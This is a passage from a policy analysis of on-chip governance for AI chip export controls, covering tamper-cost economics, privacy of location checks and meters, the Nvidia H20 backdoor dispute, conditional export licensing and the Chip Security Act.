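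The operation would also destroy some chips. If a smuggled chip costs $50,000, the laboratory work costs $25,000 and one attempt in three destroys the chip, each working chip would cost $112,500, and the smuggler would get less than half as much computing power for his money. Export controls have never kept every chip out of China, and halving the computing power that smugglers can deliver would be a substantial improvement.

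The two sides disagree mainly about how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If an attack costs *F* to develop and *m* to carry out on each chip, the cost per chip over *N* chips is:

cost per chip = *F* ÷ *N* + *m*

A software flaw that costs $100 million to find and nothing to use would add only about $700 per chip if used on 140,000 chips. A physical attack that costs $50,000 per chip would add $7 billion in total, even if it cost nothing to develop. Raising the cost per chip is therefore enough to protect against physical attacks in large-scale smuggling, but not against software flaws that many chips share. So much of the money for hardening should go to keeping the firmware small, testing it thoroughly, and giving every chip its own key.

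The need to tamper with many chips offers less protection when a few are enough. Breaking into a single chip could reveal how the module works and help the attacker look for a cheaper method, and a government hiding a small project might be willing to pay $100,000 a chip. Both problems matter less for CNAS's export proposals, which aim to reduce the flow of chips, than for an international agreement, where a treaty partner may want assurance that there are no exceptions.

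### Flaws built in at the factory

A state could also corrupt chips during production instead of attacking them one at a time. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from governments, because a hidden change in the design, at the factory or during packaging could affect every chip in a production run. An enclosure would not help, because the flaw would already be inside when the manufacturer sealed it. A random sample would include an affected chip, but inspectors would have to recognize a small change among 80 billion transistors.

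In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Caleb Withers (a co-author of CNAS's January 2024 report) and colleagues survey ways to check that a factory has made exactly the chip its designers intended. They trace the possible attacks from design through manufacturing and find that no single technique protects against them well enough. They recommend defense in depth, layering several checks so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise combines oversight of production with supply-chain tracking and an active search for violations.

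Layered checks make the most sense between governments that suspect each other's suppliers. The danger is smaller for American export controls, because the chip designer works under American law and has its own reasons to protect the product. But the designer still has to trust factories and packaging plants abroad, where a corrupt employee might copy keys or leave a weakness that a smuggler could later use.

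*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that tries to avoid trusting the AI chips at all. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The design relies on guards and inspections to make sure that the equipment is installed and wired correctly, and on network taps that record evidence. Small, simple security processors handle the steps that both sides must be able to trust, while separate, powerful AI hardware re-runs parts of the computation. The design also uses seals and signing keys, but never as the only protection.

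This design doesn't require inspectors to examine the silicon, so two rival governments could start using it with existing chips, long before anyone produces a tamper-proof accelerator. Each would have to let the other's guards into its data centers, which is a lot to ask. The design cannot replace secure hardware for enforcing export controls, because smugglers will not admit guards.

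## Privacy and the fear of a back door

In its January 2024 report, CNAS says that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors", which are hidden ways around a system's normal protections. Tamper-proofing makes it harder for owners to check that a chip has neither, because an enclosure that prevents them from altering the chip also prevents them from inspecting it.

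### Two precedents

In its December 2024 paper, CNAS concedes that some mechanisms would be ill-advised and describes what a good one should do. It should let an outsider verify how the owner uses a chip, without allowing secret surveillance or theft of intellectual property. It should have no back door, barely reduce performance, and withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip. If it restricts use, the owner should be able to predict how. It also has to be commercially viable. CNAS notes that a government back door would make chips less competitive, and that a feature customers like but can easily disable would be useless against an adversary.

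CNAS cites Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example, saying it puts the customer's security and privacy first, and the Clipper chip as a bad one. The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls, but the government planned to keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two federal agencies, and could combine the halves to decrypt a conversation. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that identified the key, so that the encryption still worked but the government couldn't decrypt the calls. The chip therefore put honest users' privacy at risk without reliably giving the government access to the calls of people who wanted to evade it.

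An operating license only loosely resembles the Clipper chip or the Secure Enclave. It gives nobody access to the owner's data, so the main complaint against the Clipper chip does not apply. But the issuer can stop a chip from working by declining to renew its license, a power the Clipper chip did not give the government over phones. The Secure Enclave is a closer match in one respect, since it too restricts what owners can do with a device they have paid for. Apple's customers know about that restriction when they buy the phone, and it mostly protects them from thieves and malicious software, whereas an export control protects the government that imposes it.

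### What each mechanism discloses

The mechanisms differ a good deal in what they reveal:

| Mechanism | What leaves the chip | Who receives it | What the recipient could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A signed random number | The landmark's operator, probably the chip designer | Roughly where the chip is, and that it is switched on and online |
| Cap on cluster size | An ID, or nothing at all | Neighboring chips, and perhaps the exporter | Which chips work together |
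| Meter | Signed counts of operations, time, power use or memory traffic | A regulator, cloud provider or treaty partner | The size and timing of the work, and perhaps its type |
| Operating license | A renewal request with the chip's ID | The license issuer | Whether the chip is still in use and, if the license is metered, how heavily |

A location check reveals nothing about the computation. CNAS adds that it doesn't reveal a precise location either, which is true if the only landmark is far away, but each closer landmark narrows the area where the chip could be. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a startup's test that located an H100 to within 500 km by timing its replies to Google data centers. For export enforcement, a landmark could record only whether the chip passed and then delete the timing data, though the chip's owner would have to trust the landmark's operator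 to do so.

A single reply from one chip reveals little, but regular replies from every exported chip would show how much AI computing power each country has and roughly where it is. They could also reveal a distributor's customers to the chip designer. Investigators want that information, but an honest distributor might worry that the designer will use it to start selling to those customers directly.

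A cap on cluster size can disclose very little, depending on how the chips enforce it. CNAS describes two methods. In one, each chip holds a list of approved peers, and chips exchange IDs before they connect. A chip that isn't on the list gets a slow connection or none. Whoever approves the peers learns which chips the owner has grouped together, and the owner needs approval to replace a broken one. In the other method, the chips count the devices on their high-speed network and slow down if there are too many, which doesn't require them to report anything.

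Metering reveals the most, and how much it reveals depends on how often the chip reports. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. Daily totals would show a competitor when the training run began, stalled and ended, which would help it predict when the new model will appear. A single year-end total would hide the schedule but still reveal the model's approximate scale. A signed statement that the run stayed below 10^26 operations would hide the total too. A trusted execution environment could produce any of the three from the same meter, so a privacy-preserving rule should require the least detailed report that settles the legal question.

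CNAS also wants to use meters for "workload classification", which means distinguishing training from other work by measurements such as power use and memory traffic. This requires more detailed data than a simple count. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting chip owners from leaks of intellectual property as a problem researchers still have to solve.

When an owner renews an operating license with a fixed expiry date, the issuer learns only that someone still wants to run the chip. With a metered license, the issuer can also work out how heavily the chip is used. If a license covers 30 days of full use and the owner needs a new one after 45 days, the chip has been running at two-thirds of its capacity. A manufacturer that issued licenses for a whole data center would know how busy its customer was, and could use that knowledge when negotiating the next sale.

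Nvidia already collects more than a location check would require, through monitoring software that data center operators can choose to install. It previewed the software in December 2025 and released it in 2026 as NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server sends data on power use, temperature, utilization, memory, networking, and errors to Nvidia's cloud service in close to real time. The program can read these measurements but cannot change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the program's source code, and owners can save a sample of its output to inspect. The Vietnamese news article *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, from CafeF, adds that the data include network delay and that a certificate built into the chip signs them before they go to Nvidia.

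These data help find failing chips, but utilization and power use could also show when a customer was training a model. Publishing the source code lets customers see what data the software sends to Nvidia, but gives them no control over how long Nvidia keeps the data or whether a US court can order Nvidia to hand them over.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales only weeks before. The regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and submit supporting material (Fortune, 2025). The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (TRT World, 2025).

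The regulator gave two main reasons, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". It didn't name the experts or describe a test of an H20.

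The second reason overstates what American researchers had found. By July 2025 there was good evidence that Nvidia's chips could support location checks, but that is different from a chip secretly performing them. Remote shutdown was much further off, since CNAS and others had concluded that AI chips still had no secure way to make their operation depend on a license. The suspicion might have come from how CNAS promotes its proposals, partly by saying that current chips already have much of the necessary technology. An American official would take this to mean that the plan is practical, but a Chinese official could read it as a description of what the chips can already do.

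Beijing also had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. CSIS notes that Beijing had used earlier export controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads, and expects it to portray even limited tracking as American overreach. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of what private buyers believed, and no evidence of a back door in the H20. But it suggests that a proposal can damage trust before anyone builds it, since the Chip Security Act was only two months old at the time and had not become law.

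Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. This is difficult for any chipmaker to prove, because showing that a chip has no hidden features would require accounting for the whole design, the firmware and every step of manufacturing.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia gave a fuller answer the following week in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch is a control that lets someone disable a device remotely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs as U.S. mulls*, Nvidia published the piece in English and Chinese and also used it to urge American policymakers to drop the idea.

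Nvidia's argument is about security more than privacy. It says good security relies on defense in depth, and that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia says its GPUs are used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, among other places. It also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental flaws in computer processors that could let a program read data it shouldn't have had access to. Governments and companies worked together to eliminate that risk, and Nvidia thinks it would be perverse for a government now to require a vulnerability.

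The historical example is again the Clipper chip, which Nvidia cites as evidence that a back door meant only for the government creates a central weakness that others can exploit, and undermines users' confidence just by existing. Nvidia also rejects the comparison between a kill switch and a phone's "remote wipe" feature, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature. It instead compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

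Nvidia is right to warn about a single point of failure, but the key that signs its firmware is already one. An operating license would add a second critical key and a license-issuing service that has to keep running. The main added danger is that an attack on the issuer could stop the chips from working.

CNAS wants the mechanisms mainly on data center AI chips, so Nvidia's list of hospital and radar equipment makes the proposals sound broader than they are. Nvidia's concern still has some basis, because CNAS also says that limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs might be useful if those chips come under export controls.

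The parking brake is a fair comparison for an operating license but not for a location check, which would tell the dealer roughly where the car was but leave the driver in control of the brake.

### What the supporters answer for

The most direct reply comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the policy arm of a nonprofit research group in San Francisco. In *The Chip Security Act*, the fund defends the bill of that name against Nvidia and several trade associations, arguing that a timed location check is not a back door, a kill switch or spyware. According to the fund, the software would be documented and use the same secure channels as Nvidia's attestation service. It couldn't see the models or data, or slow or stop the chip, even if the chip moved to another country.

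The Action Fund also contrasts location checks with the Clipper chip, which needed new hardware, gave access to private conversations and used secret algorithms. A location check would need only a software update and would read no content. The chip companies would run the checks and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Action Fund adds that companies already collect more sensitive information than a location check would, including power measurements that could reveal a customer's training schedule.

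These are good answers for a location check timed by a landmark server, but they are less convincing on who is in control. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional". A check that the law requires isn't optional, even if the owner installs the software.

Nvidia had described Fleet Intelligence as a voluntary tool, in contrast to government mandates. But on 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software still cannot disable a chip.

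The Action Fund argues that keeping location data with companies protects customers from a constant government feed. This is less reassuring to customers abroad because the companies are American, and Kellerman notes that the US government could easily subpoena their records. The Action Fund also says a check could place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). To establish that from a single reply at fiber speed, the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 ms. An official checking that a chip is not in China rarely needs such a precise location.

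None of these replies defends an operating license. The Action Fund assures readers that a smuggled chip would keep working normally, which is what CNAS's license is meant to prevent. It also relies on a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, a control that restricts a device by location. That clause wouldn't protect the license or the stricter location check, in which a chip slows itself down if it can't prove where it is. Meters don't disable anything, but they report on computation, so the assurance that nobody can monitor the chip's work doesn't apply to them either.

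CNAS says that a license "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", and that it doesn't advocate one. This is accurate in that the issuer cannot interrupt a license already on the chip. A one-year license therefore gives the customer a real guarantee for that year, but a daily license provides almost no guarantee and differs little from a kill switch. Buyers therefore need to know how long the licenses last and on what grounds the issuer may refuse a new one.

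### What would earn a buyer's trust

CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of a similar fear that the United States could control it through its software. Kellerman says the jet has no kill switch, but he cites a former US defense official who explained that it depends on a stream of updates and intelligence that the United States could cut off. Data centers with Nvidia chips likewise already depend on Nvidia for firmware and other software, so removing every governance feature would reduce that dependence but not end it.

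Open designs would ease the fear of hidden functions. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes making its mechanisms fully open source and auditable so that all parties can trust them. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data center chips, is a partial precedent. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine version 0.9 (*Public Report*, 2023). Anyone can study such a design, including experts working for a suspicious government, but they still have to confirm that the chip they bought matches it and that the open part has no hidden connection to the rest of the chip.

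An outside audit reassures buyers only if they trust the auditor. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, by Corsec, a consultancy that worked with Nvidia, reports that the H100 met Level 2 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. This is useful evidence that the chip's cryptography meets the standard, but it doesn't rule out a hidden function elsewhere on the chip. The standard also comes from a US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a foreign buyer may distrust the US government. CSIS wants NIST to lead an independent review before Congress requires any chip features. That review would probably reassure American companies and close allies, but other buyers may trust it less because NIST was one of the two agencies chosen to hold the Clipper chip's keys.

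An inspection by the buyer's own laboratory would be more convincing. Tamper-proofing makes this difficult, because a sealed chip destroys its keys when someone opens it. The manufacturer could supply unsealed samples, and the laboratory could open a few randomly chosen production chips to check whether they match. This would destroy some chips and expose trade secrets, so Nvidia might agree to it for a large government customer but is unlikely to do so for every cloud company.

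Setting a feature's limits in hardware addresses a different fear, that a harmless feature will become harmful. Suppose an owner accepts a location check that cannot disable the chip. If the check is a firmware feature, the manufacturer can later send an update that adds a lock. CNAS presents the ability to update firmware as an advantage, but it also means that a buyer's audit of the chip may no longer be accurate after an update.

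Designers could reduce this risk by leaving out any circuit that would let the location software slow or stop the processor. For an operating license, they could build in a minimum license length or a set of basic functions that no update can switch off. The government would lose some ability to react to events. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for location checks, which are useful even if they can't disable the chip. It is harder to accept for licenses, because any guarantee to the owner would also protect a smuggler.

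Shared control of keys limits what any one government can do, but the right number of signatures depends on what they authorize. If *n* parties hold keys and *k* of them must sign a license, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five parties and two required signatures, four would have to refuse before a chip stopped. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop it. An owner who fears a shutdown therefore wants licenses to need few signatures and firmware updates to need many, so that no government can change the rules by itself.

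CNAS says creating a license could require the agreement of several parties, including governments and companies. This could be worse for a buyer than relying on one issuer. Sharing keys among several holders also does little to protect foreigners if one government controls all the holders, as the US government did with the Clipper chip.

A cloud company in Malaysia could reasonably accept a location check that ran on published code, reported only a pass or fail and had no way to slow the chip. An audit by a Malaysian laboratory would give the company more reason to accept. These safeguards would not remove the risk of an operating license, because the American government has to keep the power to refuse a renewal. A buyer who accepted that known political risk would want something in return, such as chips that BIS would otherwise not let it have.

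## Who would pay, and what the features would do to sales

The main incentive CNAS proposes for chipmakers is permission to export. In January 2024, it proposed that the Commerce Department offer "advance export market commitments", which would promise chip firms future access to certain export markets if they built a specified set of security features into their controlled chips.

### A promise in place of a purchase

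The idea comes from advance market commitments, binding contracts in which a government guarantees a market for a product that nobody has developed yet. CNAS notes that they have encouraged work on new vaccines. A drug company may hesitate to spend years on a vaccine if the countries that need it most might be unable to pay. The contract assures the company of a paying customer if the vaccine works.

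Export controls stop chip firms from selling to some willing foreign customers. CNAS suggests that, in return for adding the features, the Commerce Department could promise firms not to extend the controls to new countries, or to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. It could also move towards rules about particular users and uses. These promises would require little public money, because foreign customers would pay for the chips. CNAS expects firms to find the offer attractive because the controls have already cost them a lot of revenue.

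A vaccine contract binds the government that signs it, but BIS can change an export rule. Testing whether a vaccine works is also easier than testing whether a chip can resist tampering in a foreign state's laboratory. A chipmaker could therefore spend years developing a feature and then find that BIS had changed the rule or rejected the design.

By December 2024, CNAS had kept the bargain, now called "conditional export licensing", but also recommended direct public funding for research through bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. This money would go mainly to high-risk research, where a promise of later sales is a weak incentive.

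Tao Burga, a co-author of that paper, drafted rules for the bargain in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. At the time, a firm in a partially restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without an export license. Burga wanted to cut the limit to 200 in less trusted countries but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The certificate would have allowed up to 1,500 extra chips per buyer each year, or about $37.5 million in sales.

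Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempts sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypts it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. This is good evidence that firms will adopt an existing technology to avoid needing a license. It is weaker evidence that they will invent a new one, since encryption was already mature in 2016 and tamper-proof AI chips do not exist yet.

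The limits that Burga wanted to adjust were caps that the Biden administration introduced for most countries in January 2025. The Trump administration had withdrawn that framework by July, when CNAS published *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025). A firm that had started building features to earn the higher limit would have lost its reward within months.

### What the features would cost

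The costs differ enormously in size, and CNAS has put a price on very few of them:

| Cost | Published figure | Source | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering a software location check | Under $1 million | CNAS, citing other researchers | Chip designer |
| Engineering tamper-proof hardware | No price from CNAS | | Chip designer, perhaps with public funds |
| Chip area | 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors for 10,000 security blocks | Petrie | Chip designer |
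| Performance | No estimate for a separate guarantee processor | Ansari | Chip's user |
| Delay to new products | No price from CNAS | | Chip designer |
| Verification servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | IAPS | Chip designer |
| Customer compliance | No price from CNAS | | Data centers and resellers |
| Sales lost to rivals | No price from CNAS | | Chip designer |

Nvidia could easily afford the servers. According to the news site Observer, customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of the company's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026. Total revenue for the quarter was therefore nearly $100 billion, or more than $12.5 million every 20 minutes.

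A delay could be far more expensive. If a security feature held up a chip that would bring in a tenth of that revenue, each month of delay would hold up about $3.3 billion in sales. Much of that money would still arrive later, because many customers would wait or buy an older model. But a rival without the feature could take some of the sales, which gives each firm a reason not to be the first to add it.

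The burden on customers depends mainly on how often a location check fails by mistake. In the earlier example of 100,000 exported chips, a 5 percent error rate produced about 4,950 false alarms in each round of checks. If each alarm took two hours to resolve, a round would use almost 10,000 hours of staff time. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it would use about 1,000 hours.

Lost sales could be the largest cost, and they are the hardest to estimate. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that when American firms lose market share in China, they lose revenue they need for research. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) modeled how much revenue US chipmakers would lose with less access to Chinese commercial markets. Both analyses concern the loss of a market, which is very different from selling chips with a location check to buyers in Malaysia. Some of those buyers might not buy because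 they distrust the check, but sales could still rise overall if BIS allowed exports it would otherwise refuse.

Chips are also scarce now. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago because demand has grown faster than supply. In such a market, a chipmaker can pass much of its cost on to buyers, and if one customer refuses a chip with a location check, another will probably take it. But scarcity also weakens the incentive CNAS proposes, because access to one more country is worth less to a firm that can already sell every chip it can get from its manufacturers.

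### Requiring the features by law

Congress could require the features, as the Chip Security Act would for location checks. Nvidia and several trade associations oppose the bill. Nvidia argues that built-in controls would undermine confidence in American chips, which is partly a prediction that sales would fall.

Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a mandate would force law-abiding American companies to pay for unproven tracking systems, interpret unclear rules and report false alarms, while smugglers continued to hide behind shell companies. He also argues that a chip's location means little unless one knows who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for a firm with ties to China.

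Hoefer is right that location doesn't identify the user, and his concern about compliance is reasonable, though he gives no figures. His technical objections are weaker. He says smugglers can easily route a location ping through other networks, but a detour only makes a timed, signed reply arrive later. He prefers better customer vetting and closer oversight of resellers and cloud companies, which would help but would also impose costs on honest firms.

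GeoComply and the American Security Fund (2026) argue for a mandate in a paper also titled *The Chip Security Act*. GeoComply sells location technology, so it could profit from a law that made chipmakers use it. The paper's evidence is somewhat selective. It quotes CNAS's estimate that smuggled chips account for "up to 40%" of China's AI training capability, but CNAS's median estimates implied about 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024.

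The paper's best argument is the precedent of financial sanctions. The US Treasury requires online financial companies to know where their users are, and American agencies have fined financial institutions billions of dollars in the past five years for serving people in sanctioned places. This shows that a government can make location checks an ordinary business expense. But chipmakers have less control than banks because they have already handed over the product, whereas a bank can refuse a transaction when the customer appears to be in the wrong country.

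Burga's position lies between the two sides. He thinks requiring timed location checks would be reasonable because existing chips can support them. For features that still need years of research, he prefers incentives, since a mandate could force firms to install something that slows their chips or makes them too expensive. This division seems the most sensible, because firms would need little encouragement to add the cheapest feature, and nobody yet knows what the more demanding ones would cost.

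### Market access without the features

Decisions about chip sales to China have tested whether the U.S. government would withhold market access until firms built the features. In July 2025, it lifted its ban on selling China two less powerful chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. In December, President Trump cleared the more powerful H200 for sale there under a plan that gave the U.S. government 25 percent of the revenue.

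The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the change formal in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Two years earlier, CNAS had suggested relaxing the same presumption for some Chinese customers as a reward for security features.

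According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Chinese buyer must also have export compliance procedures that include customer screening, and an independent party in the United States must test the chip's performance and security. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, also lists safeguards on remote access and a requirement that the exporter show the sale will not reduce supplies for American customers. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that sales to China are limited to half the number of chips sold in the United States. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said buyers also had to accept inspections.

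None of these announced conditions requires a location check, a meter or an operating license on the chip. Nvidia says its licenses came with "strict conditions", so individual licenses may include terms that BIS has not announced. The independent security test is closest to CNAS's proposals, but it takes place before export and does not show where the chip goes afterwards.

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (19 November 2026). About 31 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as alleged Chinese military companies. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed using "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to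 help with sales. If that is correct, a location check would have been useful even for licensed exports.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. About ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records still list several large orders as "not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

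One obstacle is that an export license from BIS does not guarantee a chipmaker a sale, because Beijing decides which chips may enter China. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had taken over the market there by August.

The approvals weaken CNAS's bargain because a firm will compare what it can sell with the features to what it can sell without them. Let *V* be the profit from full access to a market, *V*₀ the profit the firm expects there without the features, *q* the chance that the government keeps its promise, and *C* the cost of the features. If a broken promise leaves the firm no worse off than before, apart from the money it has spent, building the features pays only when:

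*q* × (*V* − *V*₀) > *C*

Suppose the market is worth $4 billion in profit, the features cost $1 billion, and the firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the promise will hold. If the firm expects no sales without the features, it can expect to gain $2 billion by building them, twice what they cost. If it instead sees a 60 percent chance of getting full access by lobbying, *V*₀ rises to $2.4 billion and the expected gain falls to $800 million. That is less than the features cost, so the firm is better off not building them.

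Revenue sharing also changes what the government gets for opening a market. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials object to exchanging national security decisions for government revenue or trade concessions. Under CNAS's bargain, the government would instead get chips that are easier to track or control, which would serve the purpose of the export restrictions.

BIS could still offer chipmakers easier exports in return for building the features. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were still completely banned from export to China in February 2026, according to GeoComply and the American Security Fund. Burga would not allow their sale to China even with the features, because a state might defeat the protections, but BIS could make it easier to sell them to countries such as Vietnam. BIS would need enough staff to judge the features, and Tom's Hardware reports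 that it has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff. Certifying each chip model once, as Burga proposes, would reduce the work. Above all, chipmakers would have to believe that BIS would block exports by firms that did not build the features, and the H200 approvals make that harder to believe.

### Renting instead of selling

Janet Egan of CNAS and Lennart Heim propose renting Chinese customers time on chips in data centers outside China rather than selling them the chips. CNAS summarizes their article *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* as arguing that outright sales reduce America's AI lead for little benefit.

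A cloud provider can cut off a customer without any new hardware, which is much the same power that an operating license would give its issuer. The chips also need less protection from tampering, because the customer never touches them.

But cutting off access does not take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. If a Chinese company rented 10,000 chips for the 290-day training run described earlier, officials who discovered the project on day 200 could still stop it, but by day 300 they would be too late. The provider would therefore have to watch for large training jobs from the start.

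Egan's strategy implies limits on what Chinese customers could rent. In *Global Compute and National Security*, she argues for keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and for denying China computing power that would give it a meaningful military or strategic advantage. Renting a Chinese developer enough chips to train a frontier model would conflict with both aims. Smaller rentals might not, especially if the provider capped the number of chips each customer could use together.

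Another objection is that Chinese companies would turn to domestic chips if an American official could cut off their supply. They probably would, but they may do so even if American companies keep selling them chips. Egan calls it an illusion that chip sales can trap China inside the American technology ecosystem, and the growth of China's own chipmakers while H200 licenses were available supports her view.

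The US government has since moved to restrict renting. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced rules that restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had recently canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips. These belong to the Blackwell generation, which Moonshot could not legally import.

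For a given chip, renting gives the United States more control than selling, and it is better suited to CNAS's simpler features. A cloud company that wants to keep buying chips would hold the ones with location checks and meters, so these features would not have to withstand an attack by the Chinese state. The main cost would be checking customers' identities and monitoring their work, and providers would probably add it to the rent.

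## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

Two schemes would put CNAS's simplest proposal, the location check, into practice. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make exporters verify that nobody has diverted their AI chips. Nvidia plans to require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, the data center monitoring software it already offers. Neither scheme includes an operating license, although the bill grew out of a plan that included something similar.

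### The plan to stop chips from starting

In early May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist, was preparing a bill on AI chips. It would have the Commerce Department write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping a chip from starting up if it was not properly licensed under the export controls.

Only Foster's tracking idea reached Congress. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with Foster and six other members. The bill has since gained a clause that works against Foster's other idea. Under the clause, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofence.

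That wording excludes more than remote shutdown. CNAS's cap on cluster size would also hinder a chip's capability, because it works by slowing the chip's connections. A meter only reports, so the Commerce Department could probably still require one. The Action Fund overstates the clause when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause limits what the bill can require, but on its face it doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding a lock voluntarily.

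### What counts as a check

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser than the location-tracker requirement that news reports often describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The Secretary has to achieve this only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

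The duty applies when a chip moves to another country or changes owner. It would therefore seem not to cover a chip that reached Malaysia before the rule took effect and stayed with the same owner.

The May 2025 text, which the House Select Committee on China published, briefly defined a chip security mechanism as one that is physical or uses software, firmware or hardware. A July 2025 draft, posted by the House Rules Committee, added examples, beginning with periodic on-site audits. The approved text still lists audits. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the options could also include location trackers and legal attestations. A legal attestation is a declaration by a company, unlike remote attestation, in which the chip signs the statement.

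Rehman counts about four options and notes that any one would satisfy the bill. The Commerce Department would choose which, so it could carry out the whole law without timing any signals.

A shell company that lied to get the chips will sign a false declaration about where they are. An audit is much better evidence than a declaration, but Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at short notice for this reason. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the Malaysian case supports the objection, because an audit in the first few weeks would have found all 2,400 chips in place.

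One advantage of the loose definition is that the owner of an air-gapped data center, which cannot respond to a landmark server, could comply through an audit instead. The definition would also let the Commerce Department combine timed checks with a few inspections, the mix that CSET's researchers preferred.

### When a check fails

The approved text would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a rule requiring companies to report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern. Before reporting, companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism.

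Supporters tend to describe a higher threshold. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a press release from the House's China committee referred to sharing credible information about possible diversion. The Action Fund has said much the same. Under the wording Rehman quotes, a chip that simply stops responding could be enough.

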